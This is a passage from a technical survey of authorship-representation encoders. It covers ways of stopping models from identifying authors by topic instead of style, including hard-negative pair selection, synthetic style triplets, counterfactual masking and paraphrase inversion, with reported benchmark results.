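The separate part in step 1 helps avoid inflated results. Mikros and Argiri picked their 22 topic-neutral measures using all 200 articles and then scored them on the same articles, so their results for both authors and topics are likely to look better than they would on new texts. Step 4 compares hiding topic words with hiding random words. If both work equally well, the gain probably comes from more varied training texts, and the model may rely on topic as much as before.

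## Choosing training pairs that topic cannot separate

Researchers can also change which texts the encoder has to tell apart, without masking any words. Contrastive training rewards matching texts by topic because two texts by the same author share a topic more often than two texts by different authors. If both kinds of pair shared a topic equally often, topic would not help the encoder, and it would have to recognise the author in some other way.

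### How LUAR draws its pairs

Most authorship encoders draw their training pairs without regard to topic. *Learning Universal Authorship Representations* (Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues, 2021) introduced LUAR, an encoder that several of the tests above use for comparison. LUAR turns a collection of texts by one author into a single vector. Each training batch contains two collections from each of 128 randomly chosen authors. A collection has up to 16 texts, and the encoder receives a 32-token excerpt from each. The positive for a collection is the same author's other collection, and the negatives are the 254 collections by the other 127 authors.

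The main version of LUAR was trained on comments by a million Reddit users. Two random users seldom write about the same topic, so most of the negative pairs are easy to separate by topic alone.

*Contrastive Learning for Authorship Verification* (2026) describes a system that still draws pairs at random, picking authors and then two texts by each. It also starts each text at a random word, which gives millions of versions of a single pair, and recombining the authors gives billions of possible negative pairs. This variety probably helps the model generalise, but it doesn't remove the topic shortcut, because a gardening post and a football post are easy to tell apart by topic however many such pairs there are.

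### Negatives from the same conversation

In *Same Author or Just Same Topic?* (2022), Wegmann, Schraagen and Nguyen tested a simple remedy, taking the negative from the same conversation as the anchor. They used Reddit comments from 100 subreddits, with 600 conversations from each. They matched each of 210,000 anchor comments with a positive by the same author and a negative by someone else. They made three versions of the data, drawing the negative from anywhere, from the same subreddit, or from the same conversation. The anchors and positives were identical in all three, so any difference between the resulting models comes from the negatives.

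They fine-tuned RoBERTa on each version and tested every model on new authors with all three kinds of negatives. The table gives the AUC, averaged over three runs.

| Negatives in training | Test: same conversation | Test: same subreddit | Test: anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (RoBERTa before fine-tuning) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Anywhere | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Same subreddit | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
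| Same conversation | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

The second row shows the fall from 0.79 to 0.58 mentioned at the beginning. The make-up of the test pairs explains most of it. In about 55% of the same-author pairs, both comments came from the same subreddit, compared with 2% of the different-author pairs drawn from anywhere. A rule that only checked for a shared subreddit would therefore reach an AUC of about 0.77 on that test, barely below the uncontrolled model's 0.79. On the same-conversation test, where every different-author pair shares a subreddit, the rule would score about 0.28. The uncontrolled model scored 0.58, so it must have learned some style as well.

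The model trained on same-conversation negatives scored about the same on all three tests. It lost 0.08 on the easy test and gained 0.11 on the hard one. Negatives from the same subreddit worked almost as well by this measure. This is useful because many collections have forum or category labels but no conversations.

Controlling the negatives this tightly also creates a new cue. Every different-author pair in the conversation version shares a conversation, but only 27% of the same-author pairs do. A rule that answers "different authors" whenever two comments come from the same conversation would reach an AUC of about 0.87 on these pairs. Wegmann and colleagues considered whether their model had learned to treat shared content as a sign of different authors. If it had, it should have done much better on pairs from the conversation version than on random ones, where the rule would do worse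 than guessing. It did slightly worse (0.69 against 0.71), so it probably had not learned the rule.

### The STEL-or-Content task

A good AUC doesn't show whether an encoder gives more weight to style or to content when the two conflict. Wegmann and colleagues tested this by adapting STEL, a set of items that covers four differences in style: formal or informal, simple or complex, with or without contractions, and with or without numbers in place of letters.

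An original STEL item has two anchor sentences with the same meaning in different styles, and two further sentences that also share a meaning and differ in style in the same way. The model has to match each sentence to the anchor in its style. Content cannot help, because the anchors and the other sentences are about different things. For STEL-or-Content, Wegmann and colleagues kept one anchor, moved the other anchor in among the answers, and removed the sentence written in that second anchor's style. An item might look like this:

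- **Anchor:** "cant believe they lost again lol"
- **Same style, different content:** "dunno why my phone keeps dying, so annoying"
- **Same content, different style:** "I find it hard to believe that they were defeated again."

The right answer is the sentence about the phone. An encoder passes the item if it places the anchor closer to that sentence than to the formal paraphrase.

Before fine-tuning, RoBERTa chose correctly in 5% of the 1,830 items. Wegmann and colleagues then trained models on triples of an anchor, a positive and a negative, using a loss that requires the negative to be farther from the anchor than the positive is, by a set margin. Accuracy was 24% with negatives from anywhere, 32% with negatives from the same subreddit and 42% with negatives from the same conversation. Training on separate pairs instead of triples gave lower scores (22%, 28% and 35%). Later work calls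 the best of these models CISR. Rivera Soto and colleagues, in their STEB benchmark, describe CISR as a model whose positives differ in topic, but Wegmann and colleagues controlled only the negatives.

An average accuracy of 0.42 is eight times RoBERTa's original score, but it is still below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The encoder chose the sentence with the same content over the one with the same style 58% of the time. Accuracy also varied widely between the four kinds of style. It was 0.69 for formality, 0.24 for simple versus complex sentences, 0.04 for contractions and 0.03 for numbers used as letters.

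The items are hard, since the wrong answer often repeats most of the anchor's words. Some are also faulty, because STEL guarantees only that one sentence of a pair is, say, more formal than the other, and the "wrong" sentence can occasionally be closer to the anchor in style. But an encoder could also get a high score merely by placing texts with the same content far apart. Wegmann and colleagues therefore advise reading the score together with results on authorship verification and the original STEL task.

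On the original task, the fine-tuned models did worse than RoBERTa did before training (0.71 to 0.73, against 0.80). Ambiguous test items may explain some of the drop. Wegmann and colleagues inspected the items on simple and complex sentences that RoBERTa had solved but the fine-tuned models consistently missed, and found 50 of 55 ambiguous. Training may still have removed some stylistic information, because a habit that an author doesn't keep up from one comment to the next doesn't help a model recognise that author.

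### What hard pairs do to the loss

Comments by different authors in the same conversation are one kind of hard negative. A hard positive is two texts by the same author on different topics. The effect of these hard pairs is clearest for an encoder that has learned only topic and gives a similarity of 0.9 to two texts on the same topic and 0.1 to any others. With one negative and the earlier example's temperature of 0.1, this encoder's loss depends entirely on how the pairs were chosen. An encoder that gives every pair the same similarity has a loss of 0.69. The last column gives the loss for the opposite rule, which treats different topics as a sign of the same author.

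| Positive | Negative | Loss, matching topics | Loss, opposite rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same topic | Other topic | 0.0003 | 8.0 |
| Same topic | Same topic (hard) | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Other topic (hard) | Other topic | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Other topic (hard) | Same topic (hard) | 8.0 | 0.0003 |

Random drawing produces mostly triples like those in the first row, which reward the encoder for matching topics. A hard negative or a hard positive on its own makes topic useless, so the encoder can lower its loss only by using style. Combining the two heavily penalizes reliance on topic, which helps the encoder unlearn a shortcut from pretraining. However, if every triple combines them, the encoder can lower its loss without learning any style by matching texts on different topics.

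Whether a model can learn the opposite rule depends on its design. An encoder turns each text into a vector separately. If the vector depended only on topic, two texts on the same topic would receive nearly the same vector, so the encoder could hardly place them far apart. This is probably one reason why CISR did not learn to give lower similarity to texts from the same conversation. A model that reads both texts together does not have this limit.

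### Finding the pairs

Most collections have no conversations, so researchers have to search for hard pairs. One way is a keyword search with BM25, a standard formula that scores texts by the words they share with a query, giving rare words more weight. For each anchor, Man and colleagues used the best BM25 matches by other authors as negatives. For a later stage of training, they converted 27.4 million texts into vectors with an embedding model trained on meaning and sorted them into 1,000 clusters to stand for topics. They then paired texts by the same author that had little content in common, and texts by different authors that had a lot in common.

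SADIRI, the encoder whose vectors Yadav and colleagues used, has the best-documented selection method, which Steven Fincke and Elizabeth Boschee describe in *Separating Style from Substance*. They trained on eight sources, including news, books, Reddit and product reviews, and used exactly two texts of more than 350 words from each author.

1. **Positives.** They calculated SentenceBERT vectors for all of an author's texts and kept the two with the lowest cosine similarity. If even those two had a similarity above 0.2, they dropped the author.
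2. **Negatives.** They grouped similar texts into clusters and filled each batch of 74 authors from about five neighbouring clusters. An author's two texts are unlike by design, so they cannot both fit in one cluster. Each author therefore joins a cluster through one text, and the other lands wherever its topic puts it. Fincke and Boschee compare the resulting shape to a dandelion.
3. **Repetition.** They rebuilt the clusters before each pass through the data, using the encoder's own latest vectors. SentenceBERT vectors worked less well for this in early tests. An encoder's own vectors show which authors it currently confuses, for whatever reason, and the reason may no longer be topic after the first pass.

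They tested the encoder on HRS, the collection in which recruited authors wrote in several genres. The table gives Success@8 in percent, averaged over several tests, for searches within one genre and across genres.

| Same-author pairs | Batches | Within genre | Across genres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Random | 57.0 | 22.5 |
| Random | Clustered | 71.3 | 31.1 |
| Least similar | Random | 56.1 | 28.9 |
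| Least similar | Clustered | 66.4 | 36.7 |

Clustered batches raised scores by 8 to 14 points in all four comparisons. Hard positives raised scores by about six points across genres but lowered them by one to five points within a genre, where an author's two texts are more likely to share a subject. Using both raised the cross-genre score from 22.5% to 36.7%. Replacing content words with their parts of speech in the simplest model, with nothing else changed, lowered the cross-genre score to 19.9%.

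Fincke and Boschee also found that more varied training data helped only when the negatives were hard. Going from Reddit alone to all eight sources raised the cross-genre score from 34.1% to 36.7% with clustered batches, but lowered it from 31.9% to 28.9% with random ones. This is probably because each training author appears in only one source. Most negatives in a random batch then come from a different kind of text than the anchor, and the encoder can reject them because a news story doesn't look like a Reddit post. Clustering puts similar texts together, which removes much of this cue.

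### Why the usual recipe for document search fails

Document search systems often work in two stages. A retriever, which is an encoder like those above, quickly finds the best 100 or so candidates. A reranker then reads the query together with each candidate and puts them in a better order. To train a reranker, developers usually take as negatives the wrong documents that the retriever ranked highest, which are those most like the query.

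Agarwal and colleagues built such a system for authorship and found this recipe "fundamentally misaligned" with the task. In document search, the right document is about the same thing as the query, but in their training data, which they selected in the same way as SADIRI's, it is deliberately about something else. If all the negatives resemble the query, the reranker can pick out the positive by choosing whichever text is least like the query. This is the case in the last row of the loss table. A reranker can learn this reversed rule because it reads both texts at once. Agarwal and colleagues call this an "anti-topic heuristic".

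The rule is useless in a real search. Given the instructions for making a curtain tie-back, it would correctly reject the other person's instructions for a rug. But it could not distinguish the same author's article about earthquakes from a stranger's article about the war in Ukraine, because neither is about curtains.

Agarwal and colleagues compared several sources for the 12 negatives that accompany each query. Some were close to the query, some close to the positive, and some random. The table gives Success@8 in percent on long (HRS1) and medium-length (HRS2) texts.

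| Negatives used to train the reranker | HRS1 | HRS2 |
|---|---|---|
| No reranker | 42.1 | 59.9 |
| Random | 40.2 | 66.4 |
| Close to the query | 34.8 | 58.8 |
| Close to the positive | 44.1 | 66.7 |
| Equal shares of all three | 48.3 | 68.4 |

Training on negatives close to the query harmed the reranker so much that the system did better without it. The mixture of negatives works because no single rule about topic rejects them all. Rejecting texts on the query's topic removes only a third of the negatives, and preferring texts on other topics doesn't separate the positive from the negatives that resemble it.

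Pair selection explains only a small part of the complete system's gain over SADIRI, the previous best, which was 22.3 points on HRS1 and 34.4 on HRS2. Most of that gain (16.1 and 25.9 points) came from a new retriever that uses SADIRI's selection method with a far larger language model, with 12 billion parameters instead of 0.3 billion. The reranker added the remaining 6.2 and 8.5 points. On HRS1, a reranker trained on random negatives lowered the score, so all 6.2 points, or 28% of the total gain, depend on choosing the negatives well. On HRS2, a reranker trained on random negatives already added 6.5 points, so choosing them well added only 2.0 more, or 6% of the total gain. Each HRS2 test had about 75 queries, so 2.0 points is one or two queries.

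These percentages are shares of only the improvement over SADIRI, which already benefited from hard positives and clustered batches. Fincke and Boschee's comparison is a better guide to how much pair selection helps, because the four versions they compare share the same model design.

### Checking the pairs before training

Running a topic-only baseline on a sample of the training pairs, instead of the test set, can detect both the topic shortcut and its reverse before training. An AUC well above 0.5 means that training will reward matching topics, and one well below 0.5 means that it will reward treating a shared topic as a sign of different authors. To avoid both, negatives should share a topic about as often as positives do. If an author's two texts come from the same forum 55% of the time, for example, about 55% of the negatives should come from the anchor's forum.

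*HALvest-Contrastive* (2024) describes a check of this kind on a collection of triples. When the anchor and the positive could come from the same document, BM25 picked the positive over the negative in 79.3% of triples with four-sentence passages, against 50% for guessing. The collection's designers therefore took the anchor and the positive from different documents. The anchor then shared little vocabulary with the positive, but still slightly more than with the negative, so some of the topic cue remained.

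Content can still help distinguish authors when the BM25 score is low. Wegmann and colleagues point out that if one comment in a conversation contains "my husband" and another contains "my wife", they are probably by different people. That clue comes from content, even though the comments share a topic.

### Authors who write about several topics

Hard positives exist only if some authors write about more than one topic. Evidence that such authors are useful predates contrastive training of encoders. In *Cross-Topic Authorship Attribution* (2014), Sapkota, Solorio and colleagues trained classifiers on Goldstein-Stewart and colleagues' collection of texts by 21 students and tested them on a topic absent from training. When a classifier that counted character sequences was trained on five topics instead of one, its accuracy on essays rose from 13.3% to 36.7%, but it also had five times as much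 training text.

In the comparison described earlier, training on four topics still beat training on one every time, even with four short texts per author in both cases. The relative gains ranged from 3.2% to 39.9%, though most amounted to between one and three percentage points. The largest was for character sequences in phone interviews, where accuracy rose from 18.8% to 26.4%.

Even this comparison doesn't isolate topic completely. Each student wrote only one text per topic in each genre, and Sapkota and colleagues cut each text into five pieces. The four texts on a single topic must therefore have been pieces of one original, while the four on different topics came from four originals. Some of the gain may come from seeing a person write on four occasions rather than one. Wang reports a related pattern in the fan fiction of the 2018 PAN task, where the number of fandoms in an author's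 training texts correlated with how well systems identified that author.

Something similar seems to hold for encoders. Rivera Soto and colleagues trained versions of LUAR on Reddit, Amazon reviews and fan fiction and tested each on all three. The Reddit version reached a Recall@8 of 68.9% on Amazon reviews and 41.6% on fan fiction, more than 80% of the scores of the versions trained on those collections. The Amazon version reached only 23.7% on Reddit, compared with 65.6% for the Reddit version. The researchers suggest that the Reddit version transfers better because Reddit users write about a wider range of topics. As evidence, they note that a plain word count, which they treat as a stand-in for topic, found the right author in 10.3% of searches on Reddit and 31.6% on Amazon.

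The number of authors also matters. Training on 100,000 Reddit authors instead of a million gave a Recall@8 of 36.7% on fan fiction, hardly better than the 36.4% from 100,000 Amazon authors. Adding more Amazon authors barely helped, though the extra authors had written fewer reviews each. Topical variety seems to help little in a small collection, but to let an encoder keep learning as the collection grows.

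### What goes wrong

Hard-pair selection can pick up mislabelled negatives, because author labels usually come from account names and some people have two accounts. If each batch held 128 authors drawn at random from a million, an anchor author's second account would appear in about one batch in 8,000. A search for the texts most similar to the anchor would find it almost at once, because the same person writes about the same things in the same way. Training would then push the two accounts apart. LUAR and SADIRI both use a temperature of 0.01, at which a negative is pushed away about 22,000 times as strongly as one whose similarity to the anchor is 0.1 lower. Removing near-duplicates, as Man and colleagues did, deals with copied texts but not with second accounts.

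Agarwal and colleagues discuss mislabelled negatives only in document search, where a document marked irrelevant is sometimes relevant. Nobody seems to have measured how common they are in authorship data. Anyone using hard negatives could read a sample of the closest matches and look for shared signatures, links or biographical details.

Positive pairs can be wrong for a similar reason. An author's two least similar texts may differ because one is a pasted press release or was written by a friend using the same account. Choosing the least similar pair for every author picks up such cases more often than random sampling would.

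A strict selection can also leave too few authors. The ceiling of 0.2 reduced SADIRI's training set from 413,169 authors to 201,673, and people who stick to one subject are the most likely to drop out. Even so, a ceiling of 0.1 gave the best cross-genre average, 37.5%, with only 129,725 authors, while a ceiling of 0.9 gave 33.7% with 401,985. Someone who starts with 2,000 authors, though, might have only a few hundred left, and would probably do better to relax the ceiling and rely on hard negatives, which don't require any author to change subject.

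The third drawback is the **loss of useful signal**. Man and colleagues ran CISR and LUAR on the same searches for authors. CISR reached an MRR of 0.609 on Amazon reviews and 0.119 on fan fiction, while LUAR reached 0.934 and 0.601. Some of LUAR's lead on the reviews must come from topic, because reviewers return to the same kinds of product. But the comparison exaggerates the loss from controlling topic. The searches compare collections of text, and LUAR learned from whole collections by a million people, while CISR learned from single comments by about 195,000.

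In Fincke and Boschee's results, hard positives lowered the within-genre score from 71.3% to 66.4% when used with clustered batches, so they are a poor choice for a system used mostly on authors writing about their usual subjects. Clustered batches, which supply hard negatives, raised the score both within and across genres. Hard negatives are therefore the safer first step for someone who doesn't know whether the authors will change subject.

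## Creating training examples that vary style and content separately

Choosing pairs from existing texts controls topic only roughly. *StyleDistance* (Patel, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from the Reddit data used to train CISR. The anchor and the positive, by the same author, praise a Spider-Man game, while the negative complains that there is no Android version. The positive is therefore still closer to the anchor in topic than the negative is.

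An exact control needs the same content in two styles, which people rarely write, because someone who has made a point in their own way has little reason to make it again in another. Bible translations and Queneau's bus journey are exceptions. Researchers have therefore made their own examples, in four main ways:

| Method | Same content, different style | Same style, different content | Author names needed? |
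|---|---|---|---|
| Near-paraphrases | A sentence rewritten without one feature | An unrelated sentence with that feature | Only for added natural text |
| Counterfactual examples | A similar text by someone else | The same text with topic words hidden | Yes |
| Content negatives | The text's own vector from a meaning encoder | Another text by the same author | Yes |
| Paraphrase inversion | A machine paraphrase | None | Not in the training loss |

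### Near-paraphrases that differ in one feature

Patel and colleagues chose 40 style features, including contractions, active voice, formal tone, long words, emojis, misspellings and sarcasm. For each feature, OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote 100 pairs of sentences with nearly the same content, one with the feature and one without it. Where a feature can't be removed completely, as with articles, the second sentence has less of it. Language models tend to produce repetitive text, so each prompt also specified a randomly chosen topic, length, point of view, tense and sentence type.

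The researchers then built triplets for each feature. For contractions, a triplet might look like this:

- **Anchor:** "I can't find the key to the shed."
- **Positive:** "They won't be at the wedding."
- **Negative, in half of the triplets:** "I cannot find the key to the shed."
- **Negative, in the other half:** "They will not be at the wedding."

The first kind of negative shares the anchor's topic, so an encoder that matches topics chooses it over the positive. The second kind has the same content as the positive, so topic doesn't help. If all the triplets used the first kind, choosing the text least like the anchor in topic would always be right. The mixture lowers that rule's accuracy to 75%.

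Patel and colleagues kept 90 training pairs for each of 40 features, which allows 40 × 90 × 89 = 320,400 combinations of anchor and positive. This matches their figure of about 320,000 triplets, but the triplets all come from only 7,200 different sentences.

They fine-tuned two versions of RoBERTa, CISR's base model. One was trained only on synthetic triplets, and the other, StyleDistance, on an equal mix of synthetic triplets and CISR's natural ones. The table gives accuracy on STEL-or-Content, the test in which a sentence in the anchor's style competes with a paraphrase of the anchor. The average weights all five features equally, so CISR's average is 0.22 here rather than the 0.42 given earlier, which gave more weight to formality and complexity.

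| Model | Formality | Complexity | Numbers for letters | Contractions | Emojis | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, no fine-tuning | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| CISR | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.22 |
| StyleDistance | 0.72 | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 |
| Synthetic triplets only | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.07 | 0.31 |

Nearly all of the improvement over CISR comes from the three features that CISR performed worst on. Scores for formality and complexity hardly changed. Even the best model selected the sentence with the same content in 69% of cases on average.

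The improvement partly carried over to authorship verification. On the PAN tasks from 2011 to 2015, StyleDistance averaged an AUC of 0.64 and CISR averaged 0.56, though CISR did slightly better on the 2011 task.

### What a list of 40 features leaves out

No list covers every way in which writers differ, but Patel and colleagues argue that the 40 features are building blocks for more complex styles. They tested this by removing some of the features from the synthetic data. Removing the six that correspond to the five in the benchmark lowered the average score from 0.31 to 0.22, and removing nine related features as well lowered it to 0.18. By their calculation, the model kept 65% of its gain over untrained RoBERTa in the first test and 50% in the second.

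The averages combine features with very different results. Accuracy on formality fell from 0.73 to 0.67 and then to 0.49, while accuracy on contractions fell from 0.22 to zero once contractions were removed from the training data. The model can apparently learn broad qualities from related features, but a specific habit has to be on the list. The score of 0.22 without the benchmark's own features is also no better than CISR's, which required no list. If an author's most distinctive habit is, say, a comma before "too", there is little reason to expect synthetic triplets to help.

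Generated sentences also have a style of their own, and Patel and colleagues noticed some repetitive patterns. Graduate students still judged that the right sentence had the intended feature 92% of the time. Better evidence of quality is that a model trained only on GPT-4's sentences did well on STEL-or-Content, which uses natural sentences. Adding natural triplets raised the average score on the original STEL task from 0.76 to 0.87 and barely lowered the STEL-or-Content score, so natural text seems to supply something that the synthetic sentences lack. All the synthetic examples are single sentences of 10 to 30 words, so they can't teach habits that only appear over a paragraph.

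### The same recipe in nine languages

Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) extended the method to Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Russian and Spanish in *mStyleDistance*. For each language, they dropped the features it lacks, such as articles in Chinese, leaving 33 to 40. Native speakers rated sentences that GPT-4 wrote directly in each language above machine translations of English pairs, except in Japanese and Hindi. In half of the triplets, the positive and negative are in a different language from the anchor, so words shared with the anchor are little help in telling them apart.

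On a version of STEL-or-Content covering 22 languages, the model scored 0.71 on formality, compared with 0.67 for the English StyleDistance and 0.63 for CISR. Its lead over CISR was larger on simplicity (0.36 against 0.23) and toxicity (0.37 against 0.19), though toxicity depends partly on content. When the researchers removed the benchmark's languages from training, the model kept 89% of its gain over the untrained base model.

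Qiu and colleagues' results don't yet show that the multilingual model is better at recognising authors, because of an unexplained discrepancy in its scores. Its reported average verification AUCs are 0.64 for Greek and 0.73 for Spanish, ahead of the English models, but its scores on the individual PAN datasets average only 0.51 and 0.62, below CISR's 0.56 and 0.67. The other models' reported averages do match their individual scores.

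### Counterfactual examples from real texts

Man and Nguyen (2024) started from real texts by known authors. Their causal graph, introduced at the start, assumes that content and style together produce a text, that only style bears on authorship, and that the two are independent. If so, changing the content of a text should not change what it reveals about its author. The ideal training example would be a counterfactual, meaning the text that would have resulted if one cause had been different and the other the same. Man and Nguyen approximate it in two ways:

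- **Same content, different style.** For each collection of an author's texts, a BM25 search finds the most similar collections by other authors. These serve as negatives.
- **Same style, different content.** A topic model (LDA) finds the words most typical of the topics in the training data. The program hides a random selection of these words in the author's collection, and the result serves as a positive.

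The training loss is contrastive, with an additional penalty if the encoder represents differently masked versions of the same collection differently.

The table gives Recall@8 in percent for models trained on Amazon reviews and tested on three kinds of text.

| Training | Amazon | Fan fiction | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive training | 82.5 | 41.7 | 23.7 |
| Positives with random words hidden | 84.5 | 42.8 | 24.5 |
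| Positives with topic words hidden | 91.7 | 50.9 | 29.3 |
| Similar texts by others as negatives | 93.1 | 51.9 | 36.3 |
| Both kinds of example, no penalty | 95.1 | 53.3 | 38.2 |
| Both kinds of example, with penalty | 96.8 | 54.9 | 40.2 |

Hiding topic words worked much better than hiding random words, so the benefit comes from more than varied training texts. On Reddit, though, most of the gain comes from the retrieved negatives, which are hard negatives of the kind described in the previous section.

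As Man and Nguyen write the loss, the positive is a masked copy of the anchor rather than a different text by the same author. The copy keeps every unmasked word, including any topic words that the random selection missed, so an encoder can match the two without learning much about style.

Across all three collections, the full method beat an earlier topic-regularised encoder by about 12 points of Recall@8 when training and test texts came from the same collection, and by about 15 when they came from different ones. If it worked only by suppressing topic, it should have gained much less within a collection, because topic is still useful there.

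Man and colleagues later compared the model with LUAR. On HRS, where recruited authors write in several genres, the counterfactual model had the higher MRR (0.366 against 0.292). On fan fiction, LUAR had the higher MRR (0.601 against 0.473). The training data probably explain some of this difference, because LUAR was trained on text from a million Reddit users, while the counterfactual model's scores match those of its version trained on Amazon data.

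### Does only style bear on authorship?

The assumption that only style is evidence of who wrote a text is false for most collections, because authors return to the same subjects. It is better treated as a decision to rely only on style, which is sensible when the authors are likely to change subject.

The assumption that style and content are independent matters more for the method, because it implies that once topic words are hidden, an author's style looks the same on any topic. Mikros and Argiri found that even some function words vary with topic. Wang also describes a 2023 argument by the linguist Jack Grieve that apparent differences in personal style are mostly differences in register, the variety of language that suits a situation. Grieve compared two columnists from similar backgrounds at the same newspaper and found that they differed mainly because they wrote in slightly different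 registers.

If Grieve is right, an author's style should change with the situation. If a program masks "stunt" and "explosion" in our film reviewer's work, the result is still a film review, with opinions and past tense, whereas the same person would write a lentil soup recipe as a series of instructions. Training on the masked copy teaches the encoder to tolerate missing words, but not how this person's writing changes between a review and a recipe. Learning that requires real texts by the same author on different subjects.

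In the student collection described earlier, a simple classifier lost little accuracy on a new topic and more in a new genre. Treating style and content as independent is therefore a workable approximation when only the topic changes, but a poorer one when the genre changes too.

### Content vectors as negatives

Huertas-Tato and colleagues create no new texts. They pass each training text through two encoders. One is the style encoder they are training, which starts from STAR, their earlier authorship model. The other is UAE, an encoder trained to match texts by meaning, whose weights stay frozen. The meaning vectors then serve as extra negatives:

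L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ⁻/τ) + Σ exp(cⱼ/τ) ) ]

The first two terms of the denominator are the same as in ordinary contrastive training. In the third, cⱼ is the similarity between the anchor's style vector and the meaning vector of the j-th text in the batch, which includes the anchor itself. With two texts from each of N authors, each anchor has one positive, N − 1 ordinary negatives and 2N content negatives. The loss falls as style vectors move away from the meaning vectors.

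A style encoder can move away from that region and still encode the topic. Suppose the meaning encoder maps film texts to (1, 0) and cooking texts to (0, 1), while the style encoder maps film texts to (−1, 0) and cooking texts to (0, −1). Every style vector then has a cosine similarity of −1 or 0 with every meaning vector, so the new term is small. Yet the style vectors reveal the topic perfectly. Huertas-Tato and colleagues also point out that meaning vectors contain some style, so the separation is bound to be imperfect.

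The main test used blog posts by authors absent from training. Accuracy at naming the author was 0.2445 for RoBERTa, 0.3463 for STAR, 0.3928 for STAR after ordinary fine-tuning on blogs, and 0.4469 with the content negatives. The blogs have category labels, mostly occupations. The share of errors that named someone in the same category fell from 11.9% with ordinary fine-tuning to 10.3% with content negatives.

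Those figures imply that same-category errors fell from about 7.2% to 5.7% of all test texts, which accounts for only 1.5 points of the 5.4-point gain. The rest came from fewer confusions between categories. This split is weak evidence for an effect on topic, but it doesn't rule one out, because "student" is a very loose topic label.

The fan fiction results are more convincing. The content negatives raised accuracy only from 0.774 to 0.792 across all authors, but from 0.507 to 0.599 among the 100 authors who had written in the most fandoms. A method that reduces reliance on topic should help most with such authors.

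STAR transferred to other collections with mixed results. On PAN attribution tasks from 2011 to 2019, it averaged 0.619 before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on blogs with content negatives lowered the average to 0.590, and the version trained on fan fiction averaged 0.635, though some of the 2019 fan fiction may also have been in its training data. Both versions did better than STAR after ordinary fine-tuning (0.584 and 0.575).

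### Rebuilding a text from its paraphrase

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2026), in *Unsupervised Style Representation Learning for AI-Text Detection via Paraphrase Inversion*, define style as whatever a paraphrase changes. Their encoder, LUSR, learns by helping another model to undo a paraphrase:

1. A language model, Mistral-7B-Instruct, paraphrases a Reddit post.
2. A frozen SentenceBERT encoder turns the original post into a meaning vector.
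3. LUSR turns the original post into a style vector.
4. A small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, receives both vectors and the paraphrase, and has to reproduce the original word by word.
5. Training adjusts LUSR and the small language model to make the original more probable.

Suppose the original is "that movie sucked lol, 2 hrs i'll never get back" and the paraphrase is "The film was disappointing and a waste of time." The paraphrase already conveys that someone disliked a film, so storing this doesn't help LUSR, but storing the writer's lack of capitals and use of "lol" does. The meaning encoder has to stay frozen because it could otherwise learn to encode these details itself, leaving fewer for LUSR to learn.

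When the researchers also trained the meaning encoder instead of freezing it, LUSR became worse at detecting machine-written text, the main purpose of their work. With five example texts from a language model, its detection score fell from 96 to 91 out of 100, measured only at false-alarm rates of 1% or less. The researchers don't report whether freezing the encoder also makes LUSR less dependent on content or better at recognising authors.

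On verification tasks from five years of PAN, LUSR reached an average AUC of 0.74, compared with 0.78 for LUAR, 0.73 for StyleDistance and 0.70 for CISR. This is a good result for an encoder whose loss uses no author names, especially as LUAR learned from a million authors and LUSR from posts by 63,184. The researchers did use account names to choose the posts, taking 16 per author and sampling across groups of authors to get a variety of styles. Someone with a completely unlabelled collection would need another way to choose varied posts.

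Some of LUAR's lead may come from topic, since same-author pairs in PAN's fan fiction tend to be closer in topic, but the comparison doesn't separate the effects of topic and style. On STEL-or-Content, LUSR scored 0.25, far above LUAR's 0.05 and slightly below StyleDistance's 0.30. LUSR still rated the text with matching content as more similar than the text with matching style in three out of four items, so it doesn't learn style alone.

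### What a paraphrase changes besides style

In the film example, the paraphrase also lost the "2 hrs". Storing that number helps LUSR rebuild the original, so training encourages it, although the number is content. The loss doesn't penalise storing content. It only removes the reward for storing what the paraphrase and the meaning vector already supply. Rivera Soto and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem, noting that the choice of meaning encoder determines what counts as style. If SentenceBERT misses some difference in meaning, LUSR may learn it as style.

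The paraphraser's habits matter too, because LUSR learns how people's posts differ from its prose. When the researchers replaced Mistral with other models, the detection score with five examples stayed at 96 for Llama-3.2-3B and fell to 93 for Ministral-8B. This suggests that the choice of paraphraser matters little for detecting machine text, but they didn't repeat the authorship tests. They also haven't tested LUSR on formal writing such as legal or medical texts. Paraphrasing may change such prose little, which would leave LUSR less to learn from.

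StyleDistance's paired sentences also don't fully separate style from content. Their average similarity in meaning was 0.88, the same as for a set of natural paraphrases, but that average can hide small differences. Some of the 40 style features change the meaning by design, such as past or present tense, first or third person, and positive or negative sentiment. For example, "I loved the soup" and "I hated the soup" differ in content. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that some features overlap with content, and they aimed only for near-exact paraphrases.

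Better prompts may not fully solve this. *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* cites researchers who found it hard to transfer style to a text without changing its content. Anyone generating pairs can at least leave out the features that alter the facts and read a sample to check that both sentences in each pair could describe the same event.

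## Removing topic through the training objective or the model's structure

Masking, pair selection and synthetic examples all change what the encoder reads during training. Researchers can also leave the texts unchanged and add a penalty for topic to the loss, build a model that stores style and content separately, or edit the vectors after training. Topic and author overlap in most collections, so removing topic information usually removes some author information too.

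### The price of removing topic completely

Let Y be the author of a text, T its topic and z its vector. Suppose someone has removed topic perfectly, so that z is independent of T and the mutual information I(z;T) is 0. What z can still hold about the author then has a ceiling:

I(z;Y) ≤ I(z;Y,T)

I(z;Y,T) = I(z;T) + I(z;Y|T) = I(z;Y|T)

I(z;Y|T) ≤ H(Y|T)

The first line holds because z contains at least as much information about the author and topic together as about the author alone. The second is the chain rule for mutual information, with the topic term equal to 0. In the third, H(Y|T) is the average number of bits still needed to identify the author once the topic is known, and no vector can supply more than that.

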